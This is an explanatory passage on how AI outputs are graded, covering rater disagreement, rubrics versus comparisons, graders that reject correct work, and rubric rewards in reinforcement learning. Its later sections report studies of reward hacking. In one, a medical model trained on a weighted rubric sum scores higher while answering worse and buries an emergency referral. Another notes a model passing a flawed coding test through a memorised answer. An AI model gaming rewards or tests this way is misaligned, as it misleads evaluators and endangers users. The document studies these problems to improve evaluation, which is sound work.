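The ordinary reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested treated split votes much like agreement. One, trained on aggregated helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed and 1.34 points apart when raters strongly favoured opposite answers. Training on every individual vote instead of the aggregate didn't solve the problem, and no ordinary reward model was better than chance at identifying the disputed pairs. On MultiPref, an LLM judge likewise declared a winner in 73% of the pairs that raters agreed on and 76% of those that strongly divided them.

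One remedy is to predict both the mean and the variance of each answer's ratings. An answer that everybody rates 3 has the same mean as one that half the raters give 1 and half give 5, but a much smaller variance. On MultiPref, this method raised the chance of ranking a randomly chosen disputed pair as more divisive than an undisputed one from 46% to 62%, with no loss of accuracy in predicting votes. The improvement is modest, but it lets developers find some of the pairs that need a closer look.

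Developers can't determine from a variance which group of raters to follow. If both answers are sound and one is just longer, the dispute is about taste, and a developer could reasonably offer users a choice. But with the two methotrexate answers, one group is right about the dose, and the daily schedule is unsafe however many raters prefer it.

### One mapping for a whole conference

Peer reviewers often score a paper on separate criteria before recommending acceptance or rejection, so researchers can study how reviewers get from the scores to the recommendation. *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review* (Lee, 2015) points out that reviewers with identical instructions can give criteria such as novelty and soundness different weights. Lee calls this commensuration bias when the weightings collectively work against the goals of science. In a regression on 32,546 grant applications to the US National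 Institutes of Health, for example, a one-point change in the score for a project's approach moved its overall score nearly five times as much as a one-point change in the score for innovation. Whether that is a bias depends on how much innovation ought to count, which the regression can't determine. *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Heesen, 2022) uses social choice theory to argue that grant reviewers often can't avoid such bias.

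In 2013, the organisers of AAAI, a large AI conference, tried to prescribe how reviewers should turn scores on individual criteria into an overall recommendation. They told reviewers to give a "strong accept" to any paper with at least one score of 5 or 6 out of 6 and no score of 1. This excluded papers with a terrible score, but a dull paper whose only strength was clear writing could still earn a strong accept, and many reviewers ignored the rule.

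Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, proposed learning the mapping from the reviews instead. If $x_{ia}$ is the list of criteria scores that reviewer $i$ gives paper $a$, and $y_{ia}$ is the overall recommendation, they look for the mapping $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \sum_a |y_{ia} - f(x_{ia})|$$

The only restriction on $f$ is that higher criteria scores must never lower the recommendation. They then replace each reviewer's recommendation with $f(x_{ia})$. In the family of loss functions they considered, only this one meets three conditions. It reproduces any recommendation that all reviewers share, it never ranks a paper below one with uniformly worse recommendations, and no reviewer can pull the result closer to their own view by misreporting. The proof assumes that every reviewer reviews every paper and that they all give a paper the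 same criteria scores.

Under that assumption, the learned mapping returns the median recommendation, so the larger group in the 60–40 example fully determines the result. Suppose the length-first majority gives the long wrong answer 8 and the short correct one 3, while the minority does the reverse. The medians are 8 and 3, the same as the majority's scores. The averages are 6 and 5, which are closer together but still put the wrong answer ahead.

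Averaging can help a minority that feels more strongly. If the length-first raters only slightly prefer the long answer, by 6 to 5, and the others give it 1 and the short correct answer 10, the short answer wins on average by 7 to 4. The median still favours the long one by 6 to 5. But averaging also rewards exaggeration, since the length-first raters could win again by reporting 10 for the long answer and 1 for the short one. *No Agreement Without Loss* (Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) studies a further drawback, a trade-off between meeting some of the three conditions and capturing what most reviewers agree on.

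Noothigattu and his colleagues applied their method to 9,197 reviews from the AI conference IJCAI 2017. Its selections overlapped by 79.2% with the papers the conference had accepted, so it would have rejected about one in five of the accepted papers.

In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) learned the mapping from a much larger dataset, 75,859 reviews from the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, and it is clearly not a weighted sum. One more point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 on a ten-point scale when the paper was weak on the other criteria, and by about 1.2 when it was strong on them. Weaknesses therefore reduce how much a strength raises the rating, which puts the mapping somewhere between full compensation and a gate. The mapping pools all reviewers, so it doesn't show that any one of them judges this way.

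Kitch and Shah estimate that applying the common mapping to every review would change about 16% of decisions, if the conference simply accepted the papers with the highest average ratings. Some of those changes could be mistakes, since a reviewer may depart from the common mapping for a good reason that the three criteria don't cover. The method also assumes the criteria scores are accurate, so a reviewer who dislikes a paper and lowers its soundness score to match would affect the result just as before.

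Noothigattu and his colleagues suggest learning separate mappings for groups such as theorists and applied researchers, but they leave open how to compute them efficiently. Such a method could identify the raters who put length first and those who put correctness first, instead of letting the larger group overrule the smaller, though someone would still have to decide which group's mapping to use.

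## Scoring by rubric, by separate criteria and by comparison

A common mapping changes only how organisers combine judgments. Organisers can also change how they collect them, by asking evaluators to compare two outputs, score each output against a rubric, judge one criterion at a time, or score the parts before giving an overall verdict. Any of these methods might stop length or layout from deciding the result, but researchers have tested some much better than others.

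### Lawyers with and without a rubric

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics against comparisons on legal work. They took 30 tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, a company that makes AI for law firms. The tasks included redrafting an indemnity clause in the client's favour and preparing questions for jurors. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six dimensions at once: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance.

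The prompt set the intended order of quality without relying on either method, but a model doesn't always follow its prompt. As a check, GPT-5.4 compared answers from neighbouring levels. It picked the excellent answer over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good answer over the intermediate one in 67 of 100. Yang and colleagues could have made the levels easier to tell apart, but they wanted the comparisons to be reasonably hard.

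The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three against a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs. The lawyers switched methods from task to task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooling all lawyers on a task | 0.150 | 0.908 |
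| Pairs in which one lawyer put the higher level ahead (ties count half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Tasks in which the pooled result put excellent above good | 53% | 83% |
| Median time | 4.7 minutes per answer | 1.9 minutes per pair |

The correlation of 0.908 makes individual lawyers look more accurate than they were. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on a task. If each has a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, independently of the others, the majority will choose it about 93% of the time. Pooling also reduces random errors in rubric scores, but if the rubric doesn't reward what separates the levels, adding lawyers won't correct that. The second row, where the gap is 12.7 points, is more relevant to someone who will have only one opinion per pair.

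The time saved depends on the number of answers. Three answers make three pairs, but six make 15. At these medians, comparing every pair of six answers would take about 29 minutes, and scoring all six by rubric about 28.

### When the worse answer is longer

The intended order was almost identical to the order of length. In 99.3% of the original pairs, the higher-level answer was longer, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. A program that only counted words would have scored 32 points higher than the lawyers. The lawyers clearly didn't all put length first, but their success at recovering the order is not good evidence that they were judging legal quality.

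Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for another 300 comparisons. They kept the excellent answer from a pair the lawyer had already judged and generated a new lower-level answer, long enough to reverse the length gap. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the other had 1,000, the new one would have about 2,000. The lawyers had preferred the excellent answer in 70.3% of the original pairs, but they preferred it in 43.7% of the new ones.

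To estimate the role of length, the researchers assumed that being longer had added $L$ percentage points to the excellent answer's share, that being shorter took the same amount away, and that everything else contributed $Q$ points both times:

$$50 + Q + L = 70.3, \qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

This gives $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$. The original preference was 20.3 points above chance, so about 66% of that margin was associated with length. The estimate is rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and its 95% interval is about 44% to 94%.

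The calculation also assumes that the new answers differed from the old ones only in length. But a model that has to write twice as many words may well add analysis, and in legal work the extra text often deals with exceptions and ambiguous wording that a client needs to know about. The true effect of length is smaller than 13.3 points if the extra words made the answers better, and larger if they were padding that made the answers worse. It would be zero if the lawyers ignored length and the long "intermediate" answers really were better than the excellent ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate a bias towards length from a preference for useful content.

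The lawyers may have noticed which answer was longer without caring much about the size of the difference, though the evidence for this is weak. In the original pairs, they chose the higher level 64.0% of the time when the length gap was at most 337 words and 65.7% of the time when it was more than 961. If they had been rewarding the content of the extra words, a much larger gap should have raised that rate more.

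Experience didn't help either. The 14 lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the higher level in 74% of comparisons, and the seven with at least 20 years chose it in 56%. The groups are small, but if the excellent answers were better in ways only an expert can recognise, the senior lawyers should have done best.

Length did not override quality in every vote, because the shorter answer still won 43.7% of the time after the reversal. But it may have done so in some votes. Suppose that 27% of votes went to the longer answer regardless of content, and that the excellent answer won 60% of the rest. The excellent answer would then have won about 71% of all votes before the reversal and 44% after it, very close to what Yang and colleagues found. As with the two camps of raters, we would need each lawyer's individual votes to tell whether everyone leaned slightly towards length or a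 few decided by length alone.

### Why the rubrics separated the answers so poorly

Excellent and intermediate answers received the same number of points on about three quarters of the criteria. Excellent answers scored higher on 14.1% of criteria and lower on 10.5%. In a rubric with 14 criteria, an excellent answer would score higher on about two and lower on one or two, so the order of the totals depends on very few criteria.

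A likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded coverage. Yang and colleagues classified 84 items from five of the rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six dimensions in the prompt, mostly completeness. A strong model told to do "intermediate" work probably still includes most of the required points. Its answer may be shallower, but scoring it only on whether those points are present won't show the difference.

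The lawyers' scores weren't bunched at the top of the scale, and leaving out the deductions for faults such as invented facts barely changed their results. Deductions mattered much more when GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics. Its average positive points rose from 9.4 for intermediate answers to 10.3 for excellent ones, but its deductions rose from 1.9 to 3.0, so the total fell from 7.5 to 7.3. Longer answers may have given it more to deduct points for.

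These results aren't enough to conclude that rubrics measure quality poorly. If the lawyers were largely rewarding length for its own sake, a rubric that gave all three levels similar scores may have been more accurate. The length reversal used only comparisons, so it didn't test whether rubric scores change when an answer gets longer. Yang and colleagues also point out that other rubrics might have done better.

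Eight language models acting as judges also recovered the intended order better by comparison than by rubric. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, put the higher level ahead in 89.0% of pairs when comparing and in 46.5% when using the rubrics. This result has the same problem, because a judge that strongly favored length would also do very well.

Vetoes matter most when one answer is better on some criteria and worse on others. The original answers had no such conflicts because all six dimensions rose and fell together. In an additional experiment, the researchers mixed the levels within each answer and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs. It ranked the answer with the higher average level first in 58% of pairs when judging by comparison and in 45% when scoring by rubric, a gap similar to the original one. No lawyers judged the mixed answers.

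### One criterion at a time

An evaluator can mark a rubric's criteria all together or one at a time. In *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional tasks, the judge receives the output and only one criterion, and returns pass or fail. It repeats this for each of the task's 15 criteria, and a formula combines the results. The judge therefore can't offset a failure on one criterion with a success on another. But it still reads the whole output each time, so an untidy page could make it mark the reasoning more harshly.

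*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of the two ways of marking. Its main subject is decision models, which are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Decision models read a whole rubric at once, so for a fair comparison the researchers ran three inexpensive LLM judges both ways: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judges marked 5,003 output-criterion pairs from nine human-labelled datasets, with each criterion worded the same both times.

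On accuracy, the two ways were usually about equal. Three judges and nine datasets make 27 cases. In 16 of them, the difference was reliably within five points, and in seven it was too uncertain to classify. The remaining four split evenly:

| Judge and dataset | Change in accuracy when the judge read the whole rubric |
|---|---|
| Gemini, essays by English learners | +6.1 points |
| Luna, essays by English learners | +5.9 points |
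| Luna, long answers to general questions | −5.3 points |
| Gemini, chatbot replies | −4.5 points |

Only the two gains remained significant after a correction for the number of cases. All six cases with pass/fail criteria were among the 16 with no meaningful difference.

The gains on the essays are hard to interpret. Luna matched the human label only 14.1% of the time when it marked one trait at a time, mainly because its marks were more than a full level too low on average. It was less harsh when it read the whole rubric. Its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax and from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary, but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. This may be because Luna moved its marks for different traits closer together, as a halo effect would. If the human raters had a halo effect too, a judge that shared it would match their labels better. We therefore can't tell from accuracy against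 human labels whether separate marking reduces the halo effect, which is the usual reason for recommending it.

Whole-rubric and separate marking were equally accurate, but they disagreed on 24.3% of Luna's verdicts, 11.6% of Gemini's and 22.6% of DeepSeek's. Some of this disagreement is random, since repeating the same whole-rubric request changed 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of verdicts on a smaller sample. Changing the method caused the rest, correcting some verdicts and making about as many others wrong. Separate marking needed 4.9 times as many requests and cost about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini.

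Neither way of marking removed the judges' shared errors. On the seven datasets with graded scales, Rao and Callison-Burch examined the wrong answers that one decision model, Jev, had given most confidently. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time when marking each criterion separately and 96.8% when reading the whole rubric, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Taking the median verdict of several judges never clearly improved on the best single judge.

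A direct test would repeat the halo check described earlier, in which only the layout changes, with each scoring method. Comparing published halo figures is a poor substitute because they vary with the statistical calibration used. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports halo values of 0.00 to 0.26 for human essay raters under one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 for the same raters under another.

Marking criteria separately seems to work better than giving a single overall score. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of AI research agents, found that fine-grained judging detected errors more accurately than holistic judging for every model it compared. Adding explicit rubric dimensions had mixed effects. The dimensions worked better for finished reports than for long records of an agent's work, where the judge had to find evidence scattered across many steps.

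Part of any such benefit may come from the information in the criteria. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) compared item-by-item rubrics with a single score from 0 to 100 for judging advice on treating diabetes. The rubrics contained criteria specific to each patient, which the judges giving a single score never saw. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of splitting up the judgment from the effect of better information.

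### Edits that pass the usual checks

Developers often revise a rubric's wording and then check that the judge still agrees with known labels on a standard test. *When Rubrics Backfire*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, shows that this check can miss serious damage. It describes natural-looking edits that kept the same criteria and didn't hurt the judge's performance on the standard test, but reduced its accuracy in another domain by up to 27.9%. The researchers call this rubric-induced preference drift. They selected the edits because they caused drift, so the figure is a worst case and doesn't indicate how much harm an ordinary revision does.

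Suppose a developer changes a line in a judge's rubric from "The answer is complete" to "The answer is complete and covers each part of the question under a clear heading". In general chat, where careful answers tend to have headings anyway, the judge's accuracy might not change. On questions about medicines, where the best answer may be two plain sentences, the new wording could make headings the deciding criterion. The developer would notice only by testing the judge on those questions.

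The study also used the drifted judges to label preferences for training. The bias carried over into the models trained on those labels, so correcting the rubric afterwards would not fix those models. A sensible precaution is to keep a small set of expert-labelled pairs for every domain the judge will cover and rerun the judge on all of them after each rubric edit.

### Holding back the verdict

People who make large business decisions have a similar problem, because an early impression of a company or a candidate can affect how they interpret everything they learn later. In 2019, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed the mediating assessments protocol as a remedy in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. According to Sydney Business Insights' *making better decisions every time*, decision makers first define the criteria,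 then assess each one independently from facts, and only then make an overall judgment. The protocol delays intuition until this last step, which is deliberately holistic and doesn't rely on a formula.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein add in *The Mediating Assessments Protocol* that the group should review each assessment separately in the decision meeting and use relative judgments where it can. For example, a manager might place a candidate in the top 10% for one skill and the third quarter for another. Sibony also suggests giving different criteria to different people. This is probably the strongest protection against a halo effect, because someone who checks only the doses in a set of answers doesn't need to see the layout.

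The evidence for the protocol is thin. In an interview printed in the NZ Herald, Kahneman and Sibony said that quantifiable evidence was very hard to get, because large strategic decisions are rare and their outcomes are difficult to compare. They pointed instead to research on hiring and to Kahneman's work for the Israeli army in the 1950s. He had interviewers score recruits separately on six traits, such as punctuality and sense of duty. The average of the six scores predicted a recruit's success much better than the loose interviews it replaced. This supports scoring the parts separately, but it doesn't support the protocol's final holistic step, because the prediction came from an average.

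*Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process* (Gardiner, 2004) offers some evidence that people can delay judgement. First impressions swayed raters who marked single essays, but raters who marked portfolios of several essays set their first impressions aside and averaged the essays' quality fairly accurately. However, these portfolios were more standardised than real ones.

An LLM judge probably can't follow the protocol within one reply. Feuer and colleagues told their judges to rule on five criteria before giving a verdict, which is the right order, but the judges' correctness and style scores still rose and fell together, so the assessments weren't independent.

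Relative scores have the same weakness as leaderboard ratings, since an answer can rank first even if every answer in the comparison gives a wrong dose. A criterion that should disqualify an answer therefore needs an absolute standard, such as whether the dose is weekly.

### Missing the dose or discounting it

The effects of these methods depend on whether the rater missed the words "every morning" or noticed them but still cared more about the headings.

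| Method | Rater who missed the wrong dose | Rater who saw it and preferred the headings |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the answers | May notice that the two schedules conflict, but still has to find out which is right | Can vote for the headings as before |
| Rubric with an item on the schedule | Has to look for the schedule | Has to mark the item as failed, but other points may make up for it |
| One criterion at a time | Has to look for the schedule, without marking layout in the same step | No longer gives the verdict, which depends on how someone combines the marks |
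| Delayed overall verdict | Checks the schedule before forming a view | Has to overrule a recorded failure, but is free to do so |

The rubric and separate marking both depend on someone having thought to include the schedule. If no item mentions it, the dangerous answer loses no marks for the dose. Comparing answers can still reveal an error nobody anticipated, which is a good reason to combine the methods.

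*CompareDR* (2026), a test of AI-written research reports, scores each report on a list of items and also compares pairs of reports under one guideline at a time, showing each pair in both orders. When a category has both kinds of score, the test averages them equally, so a report that fails an item can make up the loss by winning its comparisons.

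## Vetoes built into graders on purpose

A designer who doesn't want a report's other strengths to make up for a failed item can turn that item into a gate, so that any report that fails it scores zero. This helps only if the gate rejects the right outputs. Two widely used tests, one of mathematics and one of programming, ran for months with gates that rejected correct work.

### Correct work that scored zero

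Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked freely available language models, partly on 1,324 hard mathematics problems. A model had to end each solution with "Final answer is", the answer, and "I hope it is correct." A program extracted the answer, converted it to a symbolic expression and compared it with the reference. The model got no credit if any of these steps failed. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) shows correct answers failing at each step. The program extracted nothing from a solution that ended with "So it's" followed by the fraction 1/9, it couldn't parse "100%", and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

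Hugging Face replaced the program with a more tolerant one, Math-Verify, and rescored all 3,751 models on the leaderboard. On average, a model got credit for 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. But DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores, because they usually put the answer in a box, a mathematical notation that the old program couldn't read. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and the top 20 changed substantially. The models had seen five worked examples with the required ending, so those that ignored it had failed to follow an instruction. But the leaderboard presented the result as a measure of mathematical ability.

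More tolerant checkers still make mistakes. *TinyV* (2025) gives an example of a correct answer that Math-Verify rejects, and finds that ordinary words in the answer or the reference are the main cause of such errors. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. One checker also accepted some wrong answers. It allowed a small relative error, so any answer that was off by one passed if the reference was 10,000 or more.

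SWE-bench Verified is a programming test with 500 tasks taken from real software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and it passes only if the new code passes every test. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details of the code that the description didn't specify, so they rejected many working solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that weren't in the description. Including other problems, 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws.

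These percentages apply only to the hard tasks. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the leading models may have had little room to improve.

One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails immediately. A model that has memorized the original fix can still pass, so tests like this favour models that have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included the name of a required parameter, recalled from the software's release notes.

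OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken. The causes again included overly strict tests, but also tests that checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass.

### How false rejections add up

A solution that has to pass every test can fail because of a mistake in any one of them. Suppose a grader has $k$ gates, each of which wrongly fails a sound output with probability $e$, and the errors are independent. The output passes one gate with probability $1-e$, so it passes them all with probability

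$$(1-e)^k$$

With $e = 0.05$ and $k = 10$, this is 0.60, so about 40% of sound outputs score zero. The table gives the share of sound outputs lost for other values.

| False rejections per gate | 1 gate | 3 gates | 10 gates | 20 gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% | 88% |

For ten gates to reject only 5% of sound outputs in total, each gate would need to wrongly reject only about 0.5% of them. The total loss is smaller if the gates tend to make mistakes on the same outputs. If each of the ten gates wrongly rejects 5% of sound outputs, the total loss could range from 5%, if they all reject the same ones, to 50%, if no two reject the same one.

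The same mistakes do much less damage under a weighted sum. With ten equally weighted criteria, each mistake removes a tenth of the maximum score instead of all of it. If the error rate on each criterion is 5%, a sound output scores 95% on average, and 91% of sound outputs score at least 90%.

Real error rates are often above 5%. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct mathematics answers on average, and 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. On one set of mathematics problems, a language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers. Three independent gates with that error rate would reject 41% of sound outputs.

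The rate also depends on the outputs. One checker without reference answers rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers produce more false rejections as the models they grade get stronger. A designer who measures $e$ on routine answers will therefore probably underestimate it for the best ones.

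In training, random mistakes mostly slow the model down. If a grader wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of bad outputs and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of good ones, the average difference in reward between good and bad outputs shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

The ten gates above reject 40% of good outputs. If they never accepted a bad one, $J$ would be 0.6, and the model would still learn in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. A Qwen model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards, but a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

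Systematic rejections have a different effect, because the model can learn to avoid them. If a grader can't read boxed answers, the model learns not to box them, which does little harm. But if a grader rejects every answer without headings, the model learns to add them even to answers that are better without them.

### A reward for everything except the emergency

Replacing gates with a sum of points can also go wrong, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) shows. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer medical questions. A judge model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted sum of the criteria met.

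They then evaluated the trained model on two measures. *Rubric coverage* is its score on HealthBench's criteria for each specific question, the same kind of criteria used in training. *Appropriateness* is its score on separate HealthBench criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These check whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

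Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one against burying the referral in text.

The reward explains why a model would learn this. If the model meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, and for simplicity all the criteria are positive, its expected reward is

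$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising $p_i$ increases the score at the fixed rate $w_i/\sum_j w_j$, no matter how hard the criterion is or what else the answer gets wrong. With equal weights, a correct decision about where to send the patient adds as much to the score as a reminder to drink fluids. The model can already write the reminder, so that is the easier way to gain points.

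Before training the model, the researchers tested this incentive by editing its answers to 300 clinical cases. Under the weighted sum, mentioning a checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, and recommending a needless, risky test raised it by 0.3. Paraphrasing alone changed the reward by about one point, so neither the missing advice nor the needless test had a detectable effect.

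### Groups that count only when complete

The study's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ (or avoids the fault, for a criterion that describes one) and 0 otherwise. For group $k$, with criteria $I_k$,

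$$s_k = \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_k W_k s_k}{\sum_k W_k}$$

When a group of criteria earns reward only if all of them are met, the value of meeting one depends on the others. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria and 30% of the total weight. If the model meets each of the other two 90% of the time, independently, learning to meet the third adds 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 24% of the maximum reward. If it meets each of them only 20% of the time, learning to meet the third adds about 1%. Under a weighted sum, it would add 10% in both cases.

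Grouping can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, such as recommending a needless test. ProRubric therefore ends the description of each group with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. With these clauses, adding a recommendation for a needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points.

The judge is supposed to follow the formula, but no program multiplies the $q_i$. The judge reads the whole description of a group, including the clause, and returns one verdict. It may overlook a missed criterion, but with ten criteria in three groups, it has only three chances to reject wrongly, and each false rejection loses one group's points. Deleting the key advice lost only 2.2 points under ProRubric, far fewer than a strict veto should take away. The untrained model may already have been failing the relevant group in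 most cases, which would leave little reward to lose.

The table gives the results for the 4B model, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with other weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, word for word, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
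| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

ProRubric recovers 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum, with slightly higher coverage. But it still scores well below the untrained model on appropriateness. The untrained model's cautious answers score well on that measure but leave out much of what the rubric requires.

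Training on the weighted sum made answers four times as long, but halving the length limit barely changed appropriateness, so a length penalty like those developers apply to reward models would probably not have helped. The choice of judge doesn't explain the result, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna ranked the methods almost identically. Without a rubric, both judges preferred the untrained model's medical answers to those of the model trained on the weighted sum, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 65.7% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%.

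Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point restored appropriateness only when the penalty was strong enough to stop it learning. Fine-tuning the same model on example answers from the same collection, with no rubric reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3, which shows that the training data were sound. The fine-tuned model's coverage was about as high as ProRubric's, so a developer who cared only about these two scores would have done better with fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a medical exam, while ProRubric lost 0.1.

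### What ProRubric does and doesn't establish

The experiment is good evidence against rewarding each criterion separately. It is only weak evidence for strict gates, because partial credit for groups of criteria and a single overall score for the whole list both worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. The researchers don't claim that the strict rule is better. Marking one criterion at a time may help a judge find errors, but a reward that adds up those marks encourages the model to focus on the easy criteria.

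*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had already found that a trained model could win when judges used the rubric and lose when they judged overall quality without it. The paper attributed this to incomplete rubrics, which rewarded coverage more directly than they penalised wordiness, factual errors and irrelevance. Both explanations are probably right in part. Regrouping the criteria recovered 8.9 points, and better criteria can't explain that gain because their wording didn't change. But the model was still 19 points below where it started, and missing criteria may account for some of that gap. The failure clauses, which add requirements, brought only 2.3 points more, which could easily be due to variation between training runs.

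The damage from the weighted sum also depends on the subject. In a comparison across four domains, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. An answer can often meet a medical criterion just by mentioning something, while scientific criteria tend to require a derivation. In science, regrouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. On ResearchQA, where broad coverage is the aim, ProRubric scored slightly below the weighted sum.

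All these scores come from language models, although the researchers calibrated the main judge against physicians. Each test covers a single reply, whereas a real consultation might start with questions. ProRubric still adds up the groups' points, so it keeps some of the old incentive to write long answers. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, about three times as long as the untrained model's.

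### Gates that void the whole score

The methotrexate rubric from earlier shows how much the scope of a gate matters. The long answer with the daily dose lost only the 5 points for the schedule, out of 25. The short correct answer earned those 5 points and another 4 for its advice on overdoses. Suppose the schedule and the overdose advice form one group and everything else forms another.

| Rule | Long answer, daily dose | Short answer, weekly dose |
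|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 80% | 36% |
| Two groups, each all-or-nothing | 64% | 0.36 × 100 = 36% |
| One group, all-or-nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted sum, voided by a wrong schedule | 0% | 36% |

If the criteria are split into two groups, the dangerous answer loses 9 points for its dosing but still scores higher than the correct one. Putting all the criteria in one group gives both answers zero, because the correct answer is short and leaves out side effects and storage. The correct answer scores higher only if an error in the dosing schedule is enough by itself to void the total.

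Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use this last kind of gate to train a model that answers questions about images. They label each criterion essential or additional and compute

$$R = m_{\text{content}} \cdot m_{\text{format}} \cdot \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Each $m$ is 0 or 1. The content mask is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met (at least 0.5 but less than 1). The format mask is 0 for faults such as endless repetition or mixed languages, which can make an answer unreadable.

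This gate can be harsher than it looks because the scores $s_k$ are relative. Before applying the mask, the method stretches the raw scores on each criterion across the group of answers to the same question. Suppose one answer scores 0.92 on two essential criteria, every other answer scores at least 0.98 on both, and all these scores are above the pass threshold. The formula turns both 0.92s into 0.5, so the answer has two partly met criteria and gets a reward of zero. On three sets of training data, the full method beat ordinary answer-checking by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks. The full method also changed what was checked and how, so this gain can't be credited to the gate.

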